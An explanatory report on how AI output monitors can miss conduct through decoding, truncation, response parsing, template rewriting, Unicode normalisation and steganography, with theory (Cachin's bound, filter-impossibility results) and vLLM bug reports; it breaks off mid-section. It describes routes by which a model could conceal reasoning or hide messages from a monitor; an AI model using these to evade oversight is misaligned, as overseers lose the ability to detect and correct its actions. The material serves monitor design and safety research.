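# Could AI models evade output monitors through formatting, truncation and control tokens?

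## How model output becomes the text a monitor reads

An output monitor is a program, model or person that reads an AI model's output and looks for harmful or unauthorised conduct. Companies use monitors to stop dangerous actions before they take effect, flag suspicious sessions for investigation and catch cheating in tests. Monitors matter most for agents, which are models that call software tools and act on the results over many steps, often with nobody watching.

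A monitor rarely reads exactly what the model produced. The model outputs a sequence of numbers, which software turns into text, sorts into fields and stores in a log. Software later copies some of the log into the monitor's input. Each step can drop or change something, and the monitor will miss any misconduct in the part that was dropped. Whether models could come to exploit this depends partly on the software and partly on how training changes the models.

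A harmless example from Hugging Face's *Response Parsing*, a documentation page for the Transformers software library, illustrates the conversions. A user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco. The model is gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, and it can call a function that looks up the current weather.

### Tokens, control tokens and the chat template

Language models read and write tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model handles each token only as a number, called its token id. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the vocabulary of gpt-oss at 201,088 tokens. Nearly all of them stand for ordinary text, but a few are control tokens, reserved for marking structure such as the end of a turn or the start of a tool call.

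A program that calls the model stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (such as system, user or assistant) and content. The chat template converts this list into the single token sequence the model reads. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* notes that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", with control tokens marking where one speaker stops and another starts. Different models need different templates, even when they share a base model, and a model performs much worse with the wrong control tokens.

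For the weather request, the template produces a system message, a developer message that describes the weather function, the user's question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a format called harmony, which sorts the model's messages into channels: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for the answer meant for the user. The model generates the channel labels too, so if it labels a piece of reasoning as an answer, the downstream software has little other evidence that the text is reasoning.

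In the example, the model first writes a paragraph reasoning that the user wants the weather in San Francisco and that it should call the function that provides it. It then closes that message and opens another, addressed to the weather function, with the location written in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Finally, it produces a control token that marks the call as complete, and generation stops.

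### From token ids to text

The serving software, which runs the model and returns its replies, next decodes the token ids into text. This step loses information even when it works correctly, because many token sequences decode to the same text. The encoder, which turns text into token ids, always splits a given text the same way, and decoding those ids normally gives back the original text. But a model can generate a different split, so decoding its output and encoding the result may not give back the same tokens. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), a post by an open-source AI group about training agents, gives the example of a model writing "Hello" as two tokens, "Hel" and "lo", where the encoder would use one. If the software stores only the text, nobody can tell afterwards which split the model produced.

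Control tokens cause a related problem. Decoding software can omit them, which also removes the structure they mark, or write them out as characters, which then look like any other characters in the text.

Keeping the token ids would avoid these problems, but many developers never receive them. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that the standard interface for chat models historically returned only strings. vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, has returned the ids on request since version 0.10.2. Microsoft notes in the documentation for its agent-training software that OpenAI's public interface returns token probabilities and a usage count but not the ids. Anyone who builds a monitor on such a service has to start from the text.

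### Why generation stopped

A model may stop generating because it produces a control token that ends its turn or completes a tool call, produces a string that the developer has chosen as a stopping point, or reaches a length limit. The interface reports the cause in a separate field. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven possible values of this field for Claude models: a natural end, the token limit, a developer's stop sequence, a tool call, a pause in a long run of tool use on Anthropic's servers, a refusal, and a full context window (the most text that the model can handle at once). OpenAI's *Chat* reference describes a less detailed field, in which "stop" covers both a natural end and a developer's stop sequence, so someone reading a log can't tell the two apart. Another value means that OpenAI's content filters have omitted something.

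In the weather case, the stop reason field would indicate a tool call. If the developer had set the token limit too low, the reply could have broken off halfway through the words "San Francisco", and the field would be the clearest sign of it. This is truncation, the loss of part of an output because generation, logging or reading stopped early. When a tool call is cut off, Anthropic advises developers to resend the request with a higher limit. If a reply is streamed to the developer's program, the stop reason stays empty until near the end, so a monitor reading the reply as it arrives cannot yet determine whether it will be complete.

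Truncation can also happen after generation. Anthropic's page includes a sample function that resumes a paused turn until the turn finishes. The function returns only the last response, which Anthropic warns contains just the final part of the turn. Other samples on the page read only the first text block in a reply. This code is reasonable for a chat window, but a monitor that reused it would miss text even when the code worked as intended.

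### From text to fields

A response parser splits a model's raw output into reasoning, answer and tool calls. The parser in the Hugging Face documentation uses a schema that lists the fields of a message and gives a search pattern for each. For gpt-oss, the parser applies each field's pattern to the entire decoded string. The reasoning pattern captures text from the analysis channel, and the answer pattern captures text from the final channel. The tool-call pattern captures the message to a weather function, and further patterns extract the function's name and arguments from that message. A JSON parser then converts the arguments into data.

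Text that matches no pattern ends up in no field, and the documented rules include no check that the fields together cover the whole string. In the schema on the page, the patterns for answers and tool calls accept the end of the string in place of a closing marker, but the pattern for reasoning does not. If a token limit cut the model off while it was reasoning, the schema as written would return no reasoning.

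In the weather example, the reasoning in the raw output ends with a sentence announcing the call to the weather function, but the parsed message printed below it lacks that sentence. The parser probably didn't remove it, because the raw text places its markers in an order that the page's own patterns would not match. Most likely somebody wrote the example by hand and trimmed the reasoning. But the trimmed reasoning still reads well, so a reader who had only the parsed message would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

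Parsers also differ from one another. NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software reports "subtle behavioral differences" between the parsers of three widely used serving programs. Dynamo's own parser separates the reasoning first and looks for tool calls only in what remains, so the same characters can count as a thought or a call depending on whether the first step classes them as reasoning. Parser disagreement, in which two programs extract different content from the same output, matters here if one program feeds the tools and the other feeds the monitor.

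Parsers are more likely to produce different results when a model's output is malformed. OpenAI warns developers that models do not always produce valid JSON for a tool call and may invent parameters. Some parsers silently correct these errors, which, according to vLLM, hides what the model generated. In March 2026, according to Hugging Face, a helper function in its training library instead returned the output as plain text when parsing failed. The same faulty weather call might therefore appear as a well-formed call in one log and as text in the answer in another. For gpt-oss, OpenAI (2025) offers a shared library for both rendering and parsing, intended to preserve token sequences without loss.

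### From the log back into a prompt

The program then stores the parsed message in the transcript, the record of a model's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. It runs the weather function, adds the result and prompts the model to continue, usually by reapplying the chat template to the whole list of messages.

The second rendering seldom reproduces the first exactly. If the model wrote its JSON without spaces, the parser turns it into data, and the template then writes the data back out with a space after every comma and colon. LMSYS gives this as an example of token ids changing while the meaning stays the same. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* shows one stored message, a call to a multiplication function, rendered with an empty pair of reasoning markers when it is the last message in the conversation and without them once a tool result follows.

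Many templates make a larger change by removing old reasoning, which OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2, two Chinese open-weight models, remove the model's reasoning from before the last user message. LMSYS points out that agent software often labels text as a user message when no user wrote it, such as terminal output or a notice that parsing failed. Each of these messages can make the template remove reasoning from earlier in the same task. The log may still contain that reasoning, but a monitor that reads the latest prompt instead of the log will not see it.

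Software may also add material. OpenClaw, an agent program, repairs a conversation's history before sending it to a model, because providers have different rules for valid histories. It supplies synthetic tool results, merges consecutive user turns and strips reasoning blocks that lack a signature. If stripping would leave an assistant turn empty, it inserts a placeholder. Anyone monitoring the repaired history would read some words that the model never produced.

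Such differences are frequent enough that engineers plan for them. LMSYS built a checker that compares a session's tokens with the tokens the template would produce from the stored messages. LMSYS treats a mismatch in the control tokens, or in messages from anyone but the model, as a bug that blocks a release. The checker logs mismatches in the model's own text as non-critical, because LMSYS considers them unavoidable.

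### Why the user, the tool and the monitor see different things

Some of the divergence is deliberate, because the channels in gpt-oss exist so that different readers can get different parts of the output. OpenAI tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise the raw reasoning before showing it to users, since it can contain invented content and language that OpenAI's policies would not allow in an answer. When the model calls the weather function, the user has received nothing, or at most a summary of the reasoning. The tool executor, the program that runs the function, needs only the function's name and the location, which it receives after parsing and any repair.

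The text a monitor receives depends on where it is attached. A monitor at the tool executor receives tool calls without the model's thinking, while one on the user's side receives only the answers. Even a monitor of tool calls may cover only some of them. For example, Claude can request a web search, which runs on Anthropic's servers, in the same response as a command for the developer's machine. The search doesn't run until the developer's program has run the command, and the only sign in the response that the search is pending is its missing result. A monitor that inspects only what the developer's machine executes would check the command but miss the search.

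### The kinds of monitor

According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, monitors can observe an agent's prompt, its actions, its proposed final output and the activity inside its network. With reasoning models, they can also observe the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The main monitor designs differ in which of these they read.

| Monitor | What it usually reads | In the weather case |
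|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The parsed tool call | The function's name and the location |
| Trained classifier | The text of the answer, or a tool call with some context | No answer text yet, only the call |
| Language-model judge | The transcript, or part of it, inside a prompt | The call, plus the reasoning if the log kept it |
| Activation reader | Numbers inside the network during generation | The network's state at a chosen token |
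| Human reviewer | The transcript as a viewer displays it | The whole session, if something flagged it |

Fixed rules take little compute and are predictable. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that applies such rules before a classifier. A fixed list allows tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read files or search text, and users can add their own rules. Anthropic discards user rules that are known to permit arbitrary code, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. Its engineers concede that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Auto mode has been the default on several subscription plans since August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, so for many users a mistake in how software parses a command can determine whether anything checks it.

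A trained classifier assigns an output to categories that its developers chose in advance. OpenAI's chat interface can return the classification with the reply, giving a yes or no and a score for each category. If moderation fails, the same field can hold an error message instead, and a developer who treats a missing flag as a clean result will let that reply through unchecked. By contrast, Anthropic's safety classifiers end a reply they flag, and the stop reason becomes "refusal".

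A language-model judge is a general model that follows written instructions about what to look for. OpenAI argues for such judges because no person can realistically review 10,000 lines of complex code from a superior programmer, while a model can read another model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. If so, a conversion that drops reasoning weakens a judge more than one that drops a few spaces.

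Building the judge's prompt converts the text again. Software inserts the transcript into the instructions, the judge's chat template wraps the result, and the judge's tokenizer, which may differ from the first model's, splits it all into tokens. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) includes examples of such prompts. The judge must decide whether an agent used a user's guess as a reason for its answer. One version of the judge reads only the agent's actions, another reads only its reasoning, and a third reads both. The judge must end with a single letter in a prescribed format so that a parser can extract it, and this step can also fail.

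Activation readers bypass the parser, the template and the log because they take their data from the network while it runs, but that data can still be converted into text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (2026) studies a method that translates an internal activation into a sentence or so of English. A judge reads this explanation and picks, from a shuffled list of candidate accounts of what the network is doing, the one that follows from it. A second judge does the same from a truncated transcript, so its choice depends on what the truncation left in, just as the first judge's choice depends on the quality of the translation.

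Human reviewers mostly come after automatic monitors. In one of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss, a blocklist removed certain websites from the models' search results, a classifier checked the browsing sessions for cheating, and people then reviewed every session the classifier had flagged. Similarly, according to the trade publication IT Brief Australia, OpenAI uses a model to review its internal coding agents' sessions after they finish, rate their severity and alert staff. These reviewers can usually go back to a fuller record than the automatic monitor had, but they will only do so for sessions that reach them.

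### Accident, habit and concealment

Suppose the log of a real weather session lacked the last sentence of the model's reasoning. This could happen in three quite different ways, which people who study monitoring failures need to distinguish.

The most likely explanation is accidental loss, meaning the software would have dropped any sentence in that position. To test this, an investigator needs the original token ids and the exact version of the software that processed them, because the transcript alone is not enough. If the loss was accidental, running the same tokens through again should drop the same sentence, and harmless filler put in its place should be dropped too. Fixing the software should end the problem without any change to the model.

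A learned habit is a pattern of output that training rewarded, whether or not the model is trying to conceal anything. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the model's reasoning during training because it had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. Habits can also form by accident. vLLM warns that training cannot remove a model's JSON errors if a parser silently corrects them during training. By the same logic, if the grading software never receives text in some position, training does not discourage misconduct there. Evidence for a habit comes mostly from the training history. The pattern should become more common from one saved version of the model to the next, and it should weaken when developers change the reward and train again. It should probably also appear where there is nothing to hide,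 such as in an answer about the weather.

Odd outputs can occur without a software fault or a reward. Anthropic describes replies from Claude that are two or three tokens long, have no content, and carry a stop reason indicating a natural end. They usually follow a tool result, and a common cause is a developer's program that inserts text after every tool result. The model picks up the pattern that user text always comes next, so it ends its turn. A monitor looking for evasion could mistake these empty replies for it. Anthropic's first suggested fix is to remove the inserted text.

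Deliberate concealment means the model shapes its output to keep something from the monitor. To test for it, an investigator has to vary the monitor and the stakes. The gap should appear when the model has something to hide and information that a monitor is reading, and disappear when either is absent. That result alone would not show that the concealment is deliberate, because a model that met a monitor during training may have learned to behave differently around one without any plan. Switching to an unfamiliar monitor is more informative, because a habit fitted to the old monitor should fail against the new one, while a model that is deliberately evading the monitor should adapt. The case would be considerably stronger if the model's reasoning mentioned the monitor, but the absence of any mention would prove little, since, as *Monitoring Monitorability* acknowledges, the chain of thought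 does not represent everything the model computes.

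## What theory says about ambiguous text and undetectable messages

Two bodies of theory are relevant to whether a model's output could get past a monitor. Language-theoretic security deals with text that different programs interpret differently, such as a weather call that one log records as a tool call and another as plain text. The theory of steganography deals with messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, which a monitor can miss even when every program reads the same characters. Language-theoretic security is fairly encouraging for people who build monitors, but the theory of steganography is much less encouraging.

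### Recognising input before acting on it

Any program that takes input contains code that decides what to accept, even if nobody designed that code for the purpose. Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, is a method for designing it. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, recommends that developers define acceptable input with a grammar, which is a set of rules that generates every valid string of a format and no others. It also recommends keeping the grammar as simple as possible and checking the whole input against it before using any part.

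Many programs instead scatter their checks through the code that processes the input. *LANGSEC explained in a few slogans* calls this a "shotgun parser". By the time a late check fails, the program has already acted on the earlier part of a bad input. An agent program would make this mistake if it started running a command before the rest of the model's reply had arrived.

The preference for simple grammars comes from limits on what any algorithm can do. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) applied the Chomsky hierarchy, a standard ranking of formats, to the design of secure systems.

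| Class of format | What it allows | Can an algorithm always tell whether two grammars accept the same strings? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Sequences and repetition, but no unlimited nesting | Yes |
| Deterministic context-free | Nesting that a parser can follow from left to right without guessing | Yes |
| Context-free in general | Nesting that may be ambiguous | No |
| Context-sensitive and above | Parts whose validity depends on distant parts | No |

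The last column matters because most systems contain several parsers for the same format, and their security depends on those parsers agreeing. Where the answer is "no", developers can still find particular disagreements by testing, but no general procedure can confirm that none remain. Even a "yes" is not enough, because two parsers can accept the same strings and extract different fields from them. Momot and colleagues also concede that the known method for deterministic context-free grammars is hardly usable in practice. They recommend generating parsers directly from a shared specification.

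Intrusion detection systems in network security are a close precedent for output monitors. They check traffic for attacks on its way to a target computer. The traffic arrives in pieces, which the detection system and the target each reassemble. In 1998 Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that an attacker could exploit differences in how the two reassemble the pieces, so that the detection system saw completely different content from the target. Sassaman and colleagues conclude that a detection system that does not match its target can do more harm than good, because it gives people a false expectation of security.

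Android phones later had a similar flaw. One program verified the signature on an app package and another installed the contents, but they read the package differently, so an attacker could have one set of contents verified and another installed. According to Momot and colleagues, the eventual remedy included using the same parser for both jobs. In an agent, the monitor corresponds to the verifier and the tool executor to the installer.

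### One expression, two parse trees

Some disagreements start in the grammar itself. Suppose a grammar for arithmetic has two rules: a number is an expression, and two expressions with a minus sign between them are also an expression. The string 8 − 3 − 2 is valid, but the rules allow two parse trees, which are diagrams of how the parts fit together:

```
        −                    −
       / \                  / \
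      −   2                8   −
     / \                      / \
    8   3                    3   2

 (8 − 3) − 2 = 3      8 − (3 − 2) = 7
```

Schoolchildren learn to group from the left and get 3, but the grammar does not include that convention, so a parser that groups from the right and gets 7 also follows the rules. The designer can fix this by changing the second rule so that only a single number may follow a minus sign. The same strings remain valid, but the grammar now allows only the tree that groups from the left.

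*The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) explains that a writer who has a grammar and the full sequence of steps for applying it can produce only one string, but a reader who has the grammar and the string may find several parse trees. English sentences can be ambiguous in the same way. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either person might have been holding the telescope. A monitor that receives only text is in the reader's position.

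No algorithm can decide for every context-free grammar whether it is ambiguous, and some context-free languages have no unambiguous grammar. A designer can avoid both problems by choosing a deterministic context-free grammar, which is always unambiguous.

Programs can misread text even in formats without nesting. *Certified Splitting* (Nidhögg, 2026) gives the example of a vocabulary with two tokens, "ab" and "b". A scanner that always takes the longest match reads the text "ab" as one token. A faster program that starts a new piece at every "b" cuts the same text in two, leaving an "a" that matches no token. Tests in which "b" always stands alone would not reveal the fault.

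Nidhögg proves that an algorithm can determine whether any two regular sets of tokens ever divide an input differently or accept different inputs under longest-match scanning. If they do, the algorithm produces an example. A developer would want to know this about two programs that must find the same boundaries. But the result does not carry over directly to language models whose tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which merges pairs of characters in a ranked order rather than simply taking the longest match.

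### Malformed input and helpful repairs

An unambiguous grammar does not help if parsers accept strings outside it. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith traced 18 examples of parser disagreement to their causes. They first modeled the problem as two parsers building different trees from the same valid input, but had to revise that model. In a flaw found in the video-calling service Zoom in 2022, the server and the recipient's program both accepted bytes that were invalid in the character encoding, but counted different numbers of characters in them. As a result, the server could parse one chat message where the recipient's program parsed two. The small disagreement at one layer had become a larger one at the next, and model output passes through a similar stack of layers.

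Ali and Smith also identify truncation as a cause, where one parser treats a field as finished and the other keeps reading. In a 2003 browser flaw, the code that displayed a website's name stopped partway through the address, while the code that fetched the page read all of it. Users saw the name of a site they trusted while visiting another. A person reviewing an agent's session in a transcript viewer relies on similar display code.

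Much of this tolerance for bad input was deliberate. Jon Postel, who edited the early internet's technical standards, advised programmers to "be liberal in what you accept from others", and this helped different systems work together. Sassaman and colleagues argue that it also made parsing less consistent, and systems therefore less secure. Momot and colleagues want programs to reject invalid input outright, rather than discard the illegal part and keep the rest, or supply a missing end marker. If programs routinely make such repairs, a third-party checker cannot tell malicious errors from harmless ones that a later program will fix.

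Several practices in today's model software break these rules, including OpenClaw's history repairs and response parsers that accept the end of the string in place of a closing marker. Momot and colleagues also warn against overloaded fields, in which one value serves two purposes. OpenAI's ambiguous "stop" value is a mild example.

Momot and colleagues examined the 47 security flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016, and judged that 35 would not have occurred if the design had followed LangSec principles. Thirteen of these came mostly from scattered checks and 11 from processing invalid input. The researchers advocate LangSec and made this judgement in hindsight, but it is plausible that a library written by cryptographers had more flaws in how it read messages than in its cryptography.

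Strict parsing has a bigger downside for language models than for certificates or app packages, because models produce malformed output by accident. A strict parser would reject some legitimate tool calls, and the agent would have to try again. The rejection would at least be visible, unlike a silent repair.

LangSec also can't always determine whether a correctly parsed message is harmful. A tool call can arrive in a simple, well-defined format and still contain a shell command or a whole program. A parser can establish exactly which program the model wrote, but by Rice's theorem, a classic result in computability, no algorithm can determine for every program whether running it would do harm. *CBCL* (2026) describes a language for communication between AI agents and follows the LangSec approach of restricting what they can express. It cites von Hippel and Miyazono's argument that AI security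 is fundamentally a LangSec problem, with structured-output parsing and tool use as key points of attack. That seems right for tool calls but is less convincing for a model's reasoning or answers, which are mostly prose, because no grammar settles what a paragraph of English means.

### Equivalent encodings of the same letter

Programs can also differ in how they treat text that looks identical on a screen. Unicode, the standard for storing the world's writing systems, gives each character a number called a code point. The letter é can be stored as one code point or as two, a plain e followed by an accent mark. A program that compares code points treats these as different strings, so a fixed rule written for one form of "café" will miss the other.

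The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) classes the two as canonically equivalent, meaning they represent the same character and should always look and behave alike. Normalisation converts equivalent strings to one canonical form. One such form, NFD, splits accented letters into their parts and puts the accents in a fixed order. NFC does the same, then recombines the parts where it can. After either conversion, comparing the stored numbers shows whether two strings are canonically equivalent.

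Two further forms, NFKD and NFKC, also unify characters that represent the same underlying character but may look or behave differently. The Consortium calls this looser relationship compatibility equivalence.

| Pair | NFC or NFD unifies it | NFKC or NFKD unifies it |
|---|---|---|
| é as one code point and as two | Yes | Yes |
| The joined "fi" character and the letters f and i | No | Yes |
| A superscript 5 and an ordinary 5 | No | Yes |
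| A Latin letter and its double in another alphabet | No | No |
| The words "begin" and "start" | No | No |

The looser forms can change what a text means. NFKC turns 2⁵, which equals 32, into 25. The Consortium likens these forms to converting text to capitals, which is useful for some comparisons but damaging elsewhere. It warns developers not to apply them blindly. A monitor that received only an NFKC copy of a model's answer could get a different number from the one the model wrote.

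Letters from different alphabets that look alike remain separate under all four Unicode normalization forms. Unicode has a separate list for them, which the developer paultendo says in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* maps about 6,565 characters to their visual equivalents. The list is meant for detecting look-alikes, not for rewriting text, and its mappings sometimes conflict with NFKC. A draft of the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023) also treats look-alike detection as a separate mechanism.

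Joining two normalised strings does not always give a normalised string, because an accent at the start of the second may belong to a letter at the end of the first. A monitor that receives a reply in pieces and normalises each piece as it arrives therefore has to normalise again around the joins.

Equivalent encodings link the two theories. When a writer can choose between forms that the reader treats as the same, the choice could carry information. A canonical form removes that choice, which is part of its appeal as a defence. But it works only for equivalences that someone has listed, and such a list can't include every way to phrase a sentence.

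### The prisoners and the warden

The standard scenario for steganography comes from a 1984 paper by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through a warden who reads every message. If the warden suspects a hidden message, the plan fails. Encryption alone won't help, because the warden would notice the ciphertext, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary. In the case of AI, the warden is the monitor, and the prisoners might be two models, or one model writing notes that it will read later.

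Christian Cachin turned the warden's task into a problem of statistics. Let P be the probability distribution of ordinary letters and Q the distribution of letters with a hidden message. The warden receives one letter and has to decide which distribution it came from. How hard this is depends on the relative entropy between the two:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum is over all possible letters x, and the result is in bits. Relative entropy is zero when the distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Cachin calls a scheme perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero, in which case the warden can do no better than guess, however much computing power is available.

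When the distributions differ slightly, Cachin's model gives a limit on how well any detector can do. Suppose the relative entropy is at most e bits, and consider a detector with no false alarms. It passes every ordinary letter, so its probability of passing a letter from P is 1. Call its probability of passing a letter from Q, which is the probability of a miss, m. The relative entropy between the detector's decisions in the two cases is then log₂(1/m). Reducing a whole letter to a single decision cannot increase relative entropy, so log₂(1/m) is at most e, and therefore

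m ≥ 2^(−e)

For e = 0.1 this gives 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, so the detector misses at least 93% of the letters with hidden messages. Even if it may wrongly flag 1% of ordinary letters, the same reasoning shows that it still misses over 90% of those with hidden messages.

The limit weakens quickly as e grows. At 1 bit a detector might catch half of the messages, and at 10 bits it might catch nearly all. The warden also gains from volume, because the relative entropies of independent letters add up. A hundred letters at 0.1 bits each amount to 10 bits for a warden who judges them together. A sender who wants to stay hidden over a long correspondence needs to write very little or imitate ordinary letters almost perfectly. This constrains an agent that produces thousands of messages, unless its scheme is perfectly secure and the total stays at zero.

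The bound assumes that the warden only reads the letters, without rewriting them, and judges them by the text alone. It also assumes that the prisoners agreed in advance on how to decode the messages. Most importantly, the theorem takes e, a property of the sender's scheme, as given and offers no way to estimate it for a particular model. But the bound holds even if the warden has unlimited computing power and knows both distributions exactly. Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn later gave a version for wardens with limited computing power, in which a scheme counts as secure if no efficient algorithm can tell the two kinds of text apart.

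### When nobody knows what ordinary text looks like

Real monitors have a harder task than Cachin's warden because they have no access to P. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that the usual way of learning P is circular for a model's reasoning, because a researcher can't collect samples of harmless reasoning without already knowing which samples contain hidden messages. Samples from one model may also not help with another, since normal reasoning varies a great deal with the model and its training.

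In practice, people look for text that seems odd, often by asking another model. Anwar and colleagues object that this method can miss hidden content that looks entirely normal and flag strange wording that is a harmless product of training.

*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026) tries to give a theoretical basis for detecting hidden messages by looking for unusual text. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. The paper argues that adding a hidden message while preserving the surface meaning increases this length, because the text now has to contain both. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the paper instead uses a score based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. In a test on 300 samples, the average score clearly differed between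 ordinary text and the output of one hiding scheme.

This does not contradict Cachin. Ordinary writers make many arbitrary choices of wording, which also lengthen the shortest program that produces the text. A hidden message that replaces those choices need not make the text more complex than a typical letter. The experiment supports a detector only for that one scheme, and an average difference between texts does not show that the detector can reliably classify a single text.

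Anwar and colleagues instead test what the text enables its recipient to do. They compare how well two agents perform a task with and without the suspect text. One agent, the receiver, may know the code, while the other, the sentinel, is a trusted agent of similar ability that does not. If the text helps the receiver much more than the sentinel, it probably contains something that only the receiver can use. They call the difference between the two benefits the steganographic gap.

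Suppose, with invented numbers, that both agents solve 40% of a set of programming problems unaided. When shown the suspect reasoning, the receiver solves 70% and the sentinel 45%. The receiver's benefit is 30 percentage points and the sentinel's is 5, so the gap is 25. Dividing the gap by the receiver's benefit gives about 0.83, the share of the useful information that the sentinel could not use.

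This method can in principle expose even a perfectly secure scheme, because Cachin's limit applies only to a warden who judges the text alone. Its weakness is that the gap depends on the sentinel and the task. A sentinel less able than the receiver would produce a gap even where nothing is hidden. If the auditor tests the agents on programming and the message concerns something else, there may be no gap. Anwar and colleagues also tested the method on models, and those results belong with the experiments on hidden messages.

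### Limits on filtering outputs

A third line of theory comes from cryptography. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that sit outside a model and block harmful prompts or answers. Its result on output filters is that for every language model there is a second model, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful by some standard. No efficient filter can distinguish the second model's outputs from the first's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

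"Efficient" here means that the filter's running time grows at most polynomially, which rules out breaking the underlying cryptography by brute force. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create but take a long, predetermined amount of computation to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. The original versions depend on the difficulty of a calculation with RSA numbers, which are products of two large primes, and a quantum computer could break these puzzles. More recent versions depend on the difficulty of Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers think may resist quantum computers. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard.

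The other large assumption concerns how harm is judged. Ball and colleagues use an oracle, a function that assigns a level of harm to each output. Neither the model nor the filter can consult it while running, though they may have seen examples beforehand. The oracle represents how harmful an output, such as a complicated business plan, eventually proves to be. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. The theorem therefore applies to harm that is hard to recognise in the output, and gives no reason to doubt a monitor that looks for a command to delete a database.

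The paper's main result on prompt filters applies only to filters that run significantly faster than the model, and its proof again uses time-lock puzzles. Two other results cover filters that use any polynomial amount of time and rest on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with a malicious user through either a shared secret or a public key.

Ball and colleagues prove that no filtering method works for every possible model, using models they themselves describe as contrived. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters external to a model cannot make it safe. In defence of contrived examples, they note that cryptographers have often dismissed a weakness as artificial before somebody exploited it, as in the theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. That comparison is a fair warning to anyone who has to trust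 a model that somebody else built and might have tampered with, but it is weaker for a model produced by ordinary training, where nobody set out to defeat the filter. The output theorem also covers only filters that work from the prompt and the answer, so it does not apply to a monitor that reads a network's internal activations.

### From the theorems to a deployed model

Developers who control both the tool and the monitor can prevent parser disagreement. They can parse each output once, against a strict grammar, and give both the same result. Text that falls into no field would still reach neither. That is safer than a command that reaches only the tool, but the lost text could matter if it stayed in the model's history and the model read it again on a later turn.

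No comparable redesign exists for hidden meaning in fluent text. If eight phrasings work equally well, the choice among them can carry up to three bits of hidden information, and a monitor cannot prevent a model from choosing its words. Monitors can look for known schemes, and auditors can test what a text enables another agent to do, but neither method is a general detector.

These results show what is possible, but a real model would have to meet conditions that the theorems assume. It would need to acquire a code, which Cachin's prisoners already share, as well as a recipient that could decode it and a goal that made the effort worthwhile. It would also need enough control over its own words. A language model produces probabilities for the next token, and the serving software usually makes the random draw. A scheme that hides information in that draw needs either control over the draw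 or a model that can imitate randomness within its own computation while still writing sensibly. It takes experiments to show how far current models have got with this, and Anwar and colleagues describe the signs so far as early.

Parser disagreement requires much less of a model, which can produce malformed output without knowing that a monitor exists. If the monitor's parser drops output that the tool's parser accepts, the monitor misses the resulting action. The theory gives no estimate of how often this happens, which depends on the software and on what the model tends to write.

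## Bug reports of output lost or misfiled by serving software

Public bug reports give some idea of what a transcript can lose by accident. Most of the reports below concern vLLM, which is open source, so users who notice a fault can describe it and propose a fix. They do this in a pull request, a numbered page with the changed code, the author's explanation and the reviewers' comments. Many authors use only a username. These pages are good evidence that a fault can happen, and often of exactly how, but a poor guide to how common it is.

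### Reasoning recorded as empty

In December 2025 a user posted *GLM 4.7-FP8 Reasoning Start Issues* on vLLM's forum. The user had sent a greeting to GLM-4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, and received a reply whose reasoning field was empty. The model's reasoning, a fairly long numbered plan for answering the greeting, was in the answer field instead, followed by the marker that closes the reasoning and then the answer.

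The parser was looking for a pair of markers around the reasoning, but the output contained only the closing one. The forum's support bot attributed this to the model sometimes omitting the opening marker. The chat template may be a better explanation. According to vLLM's documentation for its *qwen3 reasoning parser*, Qwen3's template puts the opening marker in the prompt, so the model normally generates only the closing one. If GLM-4.7's template does the same, the output was normal, and this parser would report empty reasoning for every reply, as the user observed.

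No text was missing here, so a monitor that read the whole message would have been unaffected. A judge that received only the reasoning field would have had nothing to read. If its operator treated an empty field as "no reasoning to check", every message would have passed.

If thinking is on and the closing marker never appears, the Qwen3 parser treats the output as truncated and files all of it as reasoning. Hugging Face's schema for gpt-oss would leave unfinished reasoning out of every field.

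### Words overwritten where reasoning ends

vLLM can send a reply in pieces while the model is still generating it. Normally each piece is one token, so the marker that ends the reasoning arrives alone. Speculative decoding, a way of speeding up generation, guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check the guesses together. A single piece can then contain the last words of the reasoning, the marker and the start of a tool call.

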